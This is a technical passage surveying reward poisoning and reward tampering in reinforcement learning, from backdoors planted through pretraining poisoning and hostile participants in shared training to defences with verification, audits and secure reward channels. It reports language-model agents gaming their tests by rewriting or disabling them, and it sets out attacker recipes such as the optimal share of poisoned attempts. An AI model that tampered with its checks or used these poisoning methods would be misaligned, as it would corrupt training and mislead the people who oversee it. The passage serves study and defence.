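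Attackers can plant such behaviour as early as pretraining, when a model learns from text collected from the web. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command in about 92% of tests that included the trigger and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack still sometimes worked when only one part in 200,000 of the data was poisoned. Larger models were more vulnerable.

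Unlike Zhang's backdoor, which only had to survive the later training, the one Lai and colleagues planted grew stronger during it. Testing a model before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor safeguard, because a model that almost never misbehaves may still have a habit that untampered rewards will strengthen.

### Training shared among many machines

Some projects divide reinforcement learning among machines owned by different people. Each machine generates attempts and sends them to the others as text, then scores the attempts it receives and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows that a hostile participant can exploit this arrangement without tampering with the grader.

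A hostile participant submits attempts that contain the correct answer plus something extra. In one experiment, the extra part was the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning for a maths problem. The grader checked only the answer and its format, so these attempts passed and the honest models learned the phrase along with the solution. When one in four machines was hostile, almost all of the honest models' answers contained the phrase after about 40 rounds.

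Other attacks taught the models to say that 2 and 2 make 5, with a success rate of about 90%, and to import the attacker's code library, with a success rate above 50%. Another more than doubled the length of the models' answers, which makes them more expensive to run. These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, though the attacks also worked on models with 3 billion. Withholding the reference answers from participants didn't help, because an attacker could generate several solutions and use the most common answer.

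If the attacker supplies all the attempts at a task, the GRPO formula also determines how many should be poisoned. When a fraction *q* of the attempts is poisoned and passes, and the rest fail, each poisoned attempt has an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*). Their combined advantage is therefore proportional to √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is largest when *q* is one half. In a group of twelve, six poisoned attempts have a combined advantage of 6, a single one has 3.3, and twelve have none, because all the rewards are equal. Blagoev and colleagues therefore advise the attacker to fill half the group with poisoned correct answers and the other half with gibberish.

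They tested two defences. If all machines run the same model, each can check whether that model could plausibly have written every word it receives. This blocked the phrase and the code library, but not the false arithmetic, which the model might have written on its own. The other defence, which used a second model as a judge, also blocked the phrase and the library. The honest models picked up the false arithmetic at first but unlearned it after about 50 rounds. The judge accepted only 75% of good, honest solutions, though. Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, because these were correct.

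In those experiments, each honest machine ran the grader itself. During the training of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model trained on machines around the world, the machines that generated programs also executed them. In such a system, a hostile participant might also be able to falsify the test results, unless another machine repeats the tests.

Another form of shared training splits one large model into sections and gives each machine one section. *SENTINEL* (2026) flags machines in this setup whose results deviate too far from what is expected. In tests with hundreds of machines, it achieved an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attackers and false alarms, of more than 90%.

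### When the agent changes its own reward

An agent with permission to edit the tests can write to the reward channel. This allows reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes. An agent can also exploit a badly written test without changing it. For example, the calendar agent might hard-code the correct weekday for the three dates in the tests and leave the bug in place. People often call both behaviors "reward hacking", but file permissions can only prevent the agent from rewriting tests. To prevent it from exploiting badly written tests, developers have to improve them.

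Bad tests are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one study, an automated attacker was run on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. On 28.5% of them, it found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In another, 13 frontier models exploited weaknesses in the scripts that graded them, at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Graders also reject correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct.

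The harm from a faulty grader depends less on how often it is wrong than on whether the agent can trigger its errors. In one of the reviewed experiments, the grader passed any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When the grader was a language model that tended to approve certain opening phrases, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Random errors did much less damage. A model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with correct rewards.

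*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for measuring tampering, in which the agent has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The agent can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the agent solved the original problem.

Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated about 60% of the time, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six were trained on examples written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the examples that passed the tests, a common way of filtering training data, but o4-mini had passed by cheating in about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct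 cheated 96.3% of the time, almost always by disabling the test, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, hardly ever cheated.

Rewards for honest solutions can reduce tampering if the agent is able to earn them. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the tests for a set of programming problems. In many early attempts, the models rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten training steps, they went back to trying to solve the problems, most of which were too hard for them. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, kept solving problems honestly when they were easier. Limiting the number of correct solutions that counted in each step made both models start cheating sooner. According to Gupta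 and Joshi, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating 99.9% of the time on the harder problems and could solve only 1.2% of the test problems honestly.

Wu and Tang describe their set-up as a stress test because developers don't normally let an agent edit its own tests. The rates are much lower when training hasn't directly rewarded the tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of these models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. According to the assessment, ordinary training may not include such a series of tasks.

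Evidence of reward hacking in deployed models comes mainly from their developers. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, as showing that recent frontier models hack their rewards, and adds that this has sometimes caused real-world incidents. Reward hacking may have early warning signs. In the coding experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models recognised that the tests were only a stand-in for the real task and reasoned about ways to exploit them before they began doing so consistently.

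### Tampering without a target policy

An outside attacker chooses a target policy and sets the rewards to teach it, but nobody chooses a target when an agent tampers with its own rewards. Training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models raised its score by changing the problem, and another by disabling the test. The proof that full control over rewards makes any deterministic policy reachable is therefore of little help in predicting what such an agent will learn, because it shows that suitable rewards exist for each of these policies but not which rewards the agent will give itself.

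With GRPO, successful tampering can also stop the agent from learning anything more from a task. Once every attempt disables the test and gets a reward of 1, all the advantages are zero. An outside attacker could avoid this by giving different rewards to different attempts until the agent followed the target policy.

Tampering by the agent can also be easier to notice. In the experiments with editable tests, the score rose while the ability to solve the task stagnated or fell, so a separate test of that ability would have revealed the problem. Lai and colleagues' models became more accurate on both training and unseen questions because the server supplied the answers. On a separate test, they would have appeared to improve unless the test cut off their network access.

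The two threats can also combine. An attacker could deliberately add a few examples of cheating to a dataset and rely on the rewards to amplify the cheating, as happened by accident with the examples from o4-mini.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Everitt and colleagues on when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward. One design that removes this incentive is an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function. If this agent considered disabling a test, it would still judge its program by the original test, so it would gain nothing. GRPO gives no such protection, because it updates the model using whatever number the altered test produces.

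### Better mathematics from random rewards

Rewards don't fully determine what a model learns. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. The model had scored about 49% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
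|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The result depended heavily on the starting model, and also on the test. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models, every kind of reward except the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

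In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards, which favour no answer over another, to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely words more than likely ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

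Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in Python code, without running it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Under random and wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. This increase can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain, because at those accuracies even a rise to 100% would add just 11.5 points. The rest must have come from higher accuracy in answers with code, answers without it, or both.

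Memorised problems may be part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's pretraining data contained many of the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise finds that training on spurious rewards activates memorised answers, and identifies the network layers involved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping, arguing that under random rewards it mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

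In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated problems too, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. They took two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, when training had moved to higher-quality data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. In its best run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. The large difference between the average and the best run suggests that the results of training on random rewards depend heavily on chance. Picking the best run by its test score also adds information about correct answers that the rewards lacked.

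The prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text and trained an even later version of OLMo 2, which started at 20.5% accuracy. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, but accuracy never rose above 23% when the whole prompt was random text.

This is consistent with the proofs about full control, which concern rewards that consistently favour the target policy. Random rewards favour no policy, so the starting model, the prompts and the algorithm determine where training leads. Gupta and Joshi describe the cases in between with a number, *J*, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers the grader passes and minus the share of right answers it fails. A coin toss passes half of the wrong answers and fails half of the right ones, so *J* is 0, while an attacker who reversed every score would make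 it −1. If the errors are otherwise random, theory predicts that the model learns more slowly as *J* falls from 1, drifts when it is 0, and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks matched these predictions.

A developer therefore can't take a rising benchmark score as evidence that the rewards are sound. If a broken grader scored at random, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still gain 21 points on MATH-500.

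## What a learner can and cannot do when its rewards may be false

Suppose the two-state machine's file records a reward of 0 for staying and 1 for moving. These could be the true rewards, or the true rewards could be 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and an attacker has swapped them. The transitions are the same in both cases, so the files are identical and any learning algorithm will behave the same way in both.

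Suppose the learner stays on a share *x* of its steps, with later steps discounted as usual. With γ at 0.9, it earns 10*x* in the world with the attacker and 10(1 − *x*) in the honest one. These add up to 10, so it earns 5 or less in at least one world, while a learner that knew which world it was in would earn 10 in either. A learner that trusts its rewards earns 10 in the honest world and nothing in the attacker's. Tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to stay earns 5 on average in both worlds, and no rule can guarantee a higher average.

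More data doesn't help, because the attacker can swap the rewards in a million records as well as in four. If honest rewards vary at random, the attacker can copy that variation. The learner would benefit from a reason to think one world is more likely than the other. If the chance of an attack is 10%, trusting the rewards earns 9 on average. But the learner has to get that 10% estimate from something other than the rewards.

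### The general theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general form of this argument. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the learner observes. The cause may be an attacker, a software bug or a broken sensor. The theorem has three conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
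- The possible rewards are evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, including both ends.
- The learner can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function.

For every learner π, starting state and number of steps, it then holds that

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\check\pi}\, \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi)$$

Here Reg is the worst-case regret, the largest gap in any world in the class *M* between the true reward of that world's best policy and the true reward the learner gets. Even the best learner's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the worst learner's.

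The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and a different corruption function produces the same observations. A learner that earns *G* over *t* steps in the original therefore earns *t* − *G* in the mirror. If the best policy in the original earns *B* and the worst earns *W*, the best policy in the mirror earns *t* − *W*. The learner falls short of the best policy by *B* − *G* in the original and by *G* − *W* in the mirror. These shortfalls add up to *B* − *W*, so the larger is at least (*B* − *W*)/2.

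The third condition is strong because it allows observed rewards that have no connection to the true ones, which an attacker with full control can produce. To guarantee anything better, a defender has to assume something about how the false rewards relate to the true ones.

Assuming that only a few rewards are false doesn't guarantee that a learner will do well. Everitt and colleagues describe worlds in which at most two states give false rewards, high true rewards are plentiful, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. An ordinary learner can still lose 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states whose rewards might be false. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. A Bayesian learner that treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do equally badly. Both learners settle on one state, whose reward may be false. In one of the paper's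 examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

### Asking about one state from another

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it never gets evidence that its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets a learner in one state receive information about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

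Suppose at most *q* states produce false reports, and the learner can travel between all states. It can then work out every true reward in a finite expected time if it can get reports on each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states (at least three if *q* is 1). In the second case, at most *q* of the reports are false, so the majority is right.

The proof shows that the expected time is at most 4*D*|*A*|²ᴰ|*S*|³ steps, where *D* is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. For the two-state machine, with one state known to be safe, the limit is 128 steps. For ten states, two actions and a *D* of 10, it is about 42 billion. The learner in the proof explores at random, so one that explores more deliberately could be much faster.

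A majority vote also requires observers that fail independently. Three graders that write their scores to the same database count as a single observer if an attacker controls the database. An attacker who can write every report can make them all agree on the same falsehood, leaving the learner again with two worlds it can't tell apart. Decoupled feedback therefore protects better against a broken sensor than against an attacker who can change every report just before it reaches the learner.

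*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) adapts the idea to deep learners that might tamper with their own feedback. The agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, which it draws separately. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the false approval goes to the other action.

### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues also propose quantilisation, a method that needs no extra feedback. The learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. A false reward can still put a bad state on the list, but it can't make the learner choose that state every time.

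The guarantee holds if at least a share 1 − δ of the states have rewards of δ or more. With 1,000 states, one of them false, and δ set to 0.968, the list contains at least 32 states. The learner therefore picks the false one with a probability of at most about 3%, and otherwise earns at least 0.968 per step. Its expected loss is at most about 0.06 per step, compared with almost 1 for the learners that always choose the state they rank highest. If a quarter of all states are false, the best guarantee is an average reward of 0.25. If all of them may be false, there is no guarantee.

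They tested quantilisation, but not decoupled feedback, on a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. These are the average true rewards per step after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Learner | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
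| Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. Quantilisation did better, though its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, only the goal and the false tile qualify at either value of δ, so an even draw between them should earn about 0.45 in both cases. The reported figures don't match this, so the program evidently didn't behave quite like the learner in the theorem. The experiment therefore supports the general idea more than the exact guarantee.

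### When the attacker has a budget

Most theoretical work on defence assumes a limit on the total change to the rewards, *C*, rather than on the number of states with false rewards. It aims for a learner whose regret, measured in true rewards, rises only gradually as *C* grows. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) still assumes a limit on *C*.

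If the defender knows an upper limit on *C*, a standard learner needs only a small change to handle false rewards. False rewards that add up to at most *C* can shift the average of *N* observations by at most *C*/*N*. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) therefore adds a term proportional to the assumed limit divided by *N* to the learner's exploration bonus. The learner keeps trying an action until false rewards can no longer explain the action's poor results. The guarantee no longer holds if the true value of *C* exceeds the assumed limit.

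*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removed the need to know *C*. Its method maintains several learners, each built for a different guess at *C*, and randomly picks one to act in each episode. A learner built for a low *C* is more efficient but easier to mislead. In finite MDPs, the method's regret over *T* episodes is about √*T* + *C*, which matches the best possible growth rate. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) had earlier achieved regret of about √*T* + *C*² against an attacker who sees each action before deciding what to change.

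The table gives both bounds for a million episodes worth at most 1 each, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem:

| Total change *C* | √*T* + *C* | √*T* + *C*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1 trillion |

Over a million episodes, a learner can lose at most a million, so a bound above that guarantees nothing. Wei and colleagues point out that the bound √*T* + *C*² reaches the maximum possible loss once *C* is as large as √*T*. An attacker who changes the rewards by an average of 0.01 per episode makes *C* that large after 10,000 episodes. Against the same attacker, the bound √*T* + *C* still limits the average loss to about 0.01 per episode, though that limit does not keep shrinking with experience. Under full control, *C* can be as large as *T*,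 and then this bound guarantees nothing either.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that, in some problems, any algorithm must lose an amount proportional to *C*, even if it knows *C* in advance.

Wei and colleagues' definition of *C* weakens the guarantee further, because it counts the largest change the attacker would make to any action's expected reward in each round, whether or not the learner takes that action. On the news site, removing all the clicks of a rival article with a 5% click rate adds 0.05 to *C* per visit, or 500,000 over ten million visits. Against a UCB learner, the attacker would remove only about 1,100 clicks. Showing the 4% article every time loses the site 100,000 clicks, which is well below the bound of about 503,000, so the guarantee does not limit the damage from this attack.

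The count is different for a strong attacker, who sees the learner's action first, whereas a weak attacker has to fix the changes to all actions beforehand. A strong attacker can alter just the reward that is about to arrive, so each missing click adds at most 1 to *C*. Chen and colleagues' bound covers this case. Rangi and colleagues use it to show that their attack on episodic learners, which changes rewards and actions by a total of about √*T*, is close to the smallest that can succeed. If the total grew more slowly than √*T*, Chen and colleagues' learner would still approach the best policy. Robust algorithms can therefore force an attacker to make more changes, which matters to a seller who pays for fake reviews but not to someone who can freely rewrite the whole file.

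*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* takes a more practical approach and trains a system to cope with false rewards without telling it whether an attacker is present. Such training can teach a system which of two explanations is usually right, but it can't teach it to distinguish two worlds that produce the same rewards.

### When the attacker changes as little as possible

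Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that lets the target policy beat every other deterministic policy by at least ε. They measure the change by the square root of the sum of squared changes to individual rewards, and set no limit on its size. They score each policy by its expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the scale of a single step.

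In a single choice between staying and moving, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and an attacker wants moving to appear better by 0.2. The smallest change that achieves this makes the rewards 0.4 and 0.6. A defender who expects a margin of 0.2 and sees exactly that lead has reason to suspect tampering, because an attacker who minimises changes stops once the margin is reached. Under this assumption, the true rewards must be 0.4 + α for staying and 0.6 − α for moving, with α at least zero. They always add up to 1, so choosing by coin toss earns 0.5 on average whatever α is. Moving more than half the time could earn an arbitrarily low reward if α is large, while staying more than half the time earns less than 0.5 if α is zero.

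The general defence solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho(\pi, R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R \text{ being the smallest attack on } R$$

where ρ is a policy's score, *R̂* is the observed reward function and *R* ranges over the true reward functions that fit it. The defender can find the target policy by solving the MDP with the observed rewards. The next step is to compare it with each policy that differs from it in a single state. Wherever the target leads by exactly ε, the attacker may have pushed the rewards just far enough. Each such case gives one direction in which the true rewards may differ from the observed ones. The problem then becomes

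$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle \psi, \hat R \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \psi^{(s,a)} - \psi^{\dagger},\ \psi \rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for each such pair } (s,a)$$

Here ψ gives the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. ψ† gives the target policy's shares, and ψ⁽ˢ'ᵃ⁾ gives those of the policy that differs from the target only by taking *a* in *s*. The conditions admit only policies that do not lose from any difference in the suspected directions. The problem is a linear program, so standard software solves it quickly.

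If the assumption holds, the defence policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the observed rewards, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum from poisoned data. A further bound relates the loss with the defence to *L*, the loss without it. When actions don't affect the next state, the loss with the defence is at most the larger of *d* and ½(*L* + ε) + *d* − ε, where *d* is how far the defence policy falls short of the target under the observed rewards. In the example, *L* is 1 and *d* is 0.1, which gives 0.5, the same loss as tossing a coin. When actions strongly affect the next state, this bound may fail, and the defence can do worse than the target policy.

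Banihashem and colleagues tested the method on the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues had used for their attacks. Under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34, the defence policy 0.03 and the target policy −0.42. Like the target policy, the defence policy goes right in three of the states, but in the fourth it goes left 94% of the time. In a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, the defence clearly improved on the target policy as long as the defender's estimate of ε was at least as large as the attacker's actual margin.

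That estimate is a weak point. If the attacker's margin is higher than the estimate, the method finds no suspicious leads and returns the target policy. If nobody has tampered with the rewards and the estimate is too high, the method still treats them as suspicious. A learner whose true rewards were 0.4 and 0.6 would then choose between the two options with equal probability and earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. Random noise added after the attack also hurts, because it hides which leads were exactly ε. A looser test for equality helps with noisy rewards but can lower the score when there is no noise.

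The guarantee can be false if the attacker doesn't minimise the change. Suppose the observed rewards are 5 for staying and 5.2 for moving. The lead is again exactly 0.2, so the method's guarantee is an average of 5.1, but the coin toss still earns 0.5. The published version, *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), examines how much the defender must know about how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the measure could be anything, no guarantee is possible. If the defender knows that it is the sum of the changes or the square root of the sum of their squares, the problem is easy to solve. If the attacker minimises only the largest single change, no guarantee is possible for some observed rewards.

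*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies an attacker with an unlimited budget who adjusts the margin from round to round. The defender learns which estimate to use, and over *T* rounds its shortfall against the best fixed estimate grows only as √*T*. However, the defender receives trusted feedback after each round, in the form of its policy's score under the true rewards. An attacker who controlled everything the learner receives would falsify that score too.

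### Paying for some true rewards

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) works out how much trusted feedback a bandit learner needs. In any round, the learner can request a check that reveals the true reward. In unchecked rounds, the attacker may replace the reward with any value from 0 to 1.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC ("explore then commit"), checks every reward while it compares the actions. Once the chance of having picked the wrong action is no more than 1/*T*, it takes the chosen action for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to influence. The expected number of checks is at most proportional to

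$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where *i*\* is the best action and Δᵢ is the gap between its average reward and that of action *i*. The regret grows as log *T*, as it would without an attacker. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no learner can keep its regret that low with checks that grow more slowly than log *T*.

The number of checks can still be large when the gap is small. On the news site, where the gap is 0.01, the formula gives about 161,000 checks for ten million visits (1.6%) and 184,000 for a hundred million (under 0.2%), leaving out constants. With a gap of 0.1, ten million visits would need only about 1,600 checks.

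Secure-ETC doesn't use rewards after it commits, so it wouldn't adapt if readers' tastes changed. Rangi and colleagues also offer Secure-UCB, which keeps learning while it checks rewards and needs a number of checks of the same order as Secure-ETC.

A learner limited to *N* checks for *K* actions can't always recover. If the attacker has no budget limit, on some problems any such learner loses at least a constant times *T*√(*K*/*N*). With two articles and 20,000 checks, the square root is 0.01, and halving it takes four times as many checks. Some loss remains because 10,000 checks per article can't reliably separate averages that differ by much less than 0.01.

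Against weak attackers with a budget of *C*, the Secure-BARBAR algorithm loses roughly the smaller of *C* and *T*/√*N*, ignoring constants and logarithms, where *T* is the number of visits and *N* is the number of checks. With 10,000 checks over ten million visits, *T*/√*N* is 100,000, however many of the unchecked rewards are false. Without checks, the loss could keep growing with *C*.

Rangi and colleagues left open the extension to problems with several states. In such problems, a learner would have to reach each state where it needs to check a reward, but a poisoned policy may lead it to other states.

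### Protecting the reward channel

Rangi and colleagues name secure channels and audits as ways to obtain true rewards. Both are outside the learner, and whether they work depends on which parts of the system the attacker can alter.

A secure channel can authenticate each reward by having the grader attach a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The learner rejects any record whose code doesn't match. The code should cover the state, the action and the position in the sequence as well as the reward, or an attacker could attach a genuine reward to the wrong action. Numbering the records also exposes deletions, such as those made by the filter that taught Composer to issue broken commands. These measures protect against someone who tampers with records between the grader and the learner. They don't stop anyone who controls the grader or has its key, and they don't filter out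 clicks that someone paid for.

If nobody can edit the logs afterwards, an auditor can use them to compare the rewards that the learner received with the original events. This finds nothing if the attacker can also change the original events. When an attacker removes about 1,100 of a rival article's clicks over ten million visits, an auditor who samples visits at random needs about 27,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a false record. An auditor who samples only the visits on which the site showed the rival needs about 60, because all the false records come from those visits and make up 5% of them. Auditors should therefore check a minimum number of records for every action, including those that the learner has almost stopped taking.

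Separating write access prevents any single account from changing all of the task, grader, scores and logs. A coding agent's grader can run a clean copy of the tests on a machine the agent can't reach, so the agent can't disable them. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the reward code makes it harder to gain full control through one insider or one stolen password. None of these measures helps if the tests were bad to begin with. They also wouldn't have stopped Lai and colleagues' server, which supplied correct answers without changing any rewards.

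Held-out evaluation measures the finished policy with data that never passes through the training channel. A site needs about 6,700 trusted visits for each policy to tell a click rate of 4% from one of 5%, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than Secure-ETC's checks, because the test compares only two policies and accepts a much higher risk of error. Held-out evaluation can catch a general loss of quality, but it will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know or a behavior they didn't think to measure. It also has to use a different kind of feedback than training does, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

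Limits on permitted actions protect the operator even if every reward is false and no one notices. If all the policies that the limits allow have true values between 8 and 10, an attacker can reduce the true value by at most 2. However, the learner can't discover anything better outside the limits, and someone has to know enough about the true rewards to set the limits.

After an attack is discovered, the operator can roll back to an earlier version of the policy. This stops the poisoned policy but doesn't undo the harm it has already done. The operator also needs to know which version is clean. A system that releases a new version every five hours produces more than 30 in a week, and without logs it may be impossible to tell which of them learned from false rewards. If the false records stay in the training file, the next round of training will produce the same policy again. In Lai and colleagues'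 attack, the model already had the harmful habit just before reinforcement learning began, so going back to that version would not have removed it.
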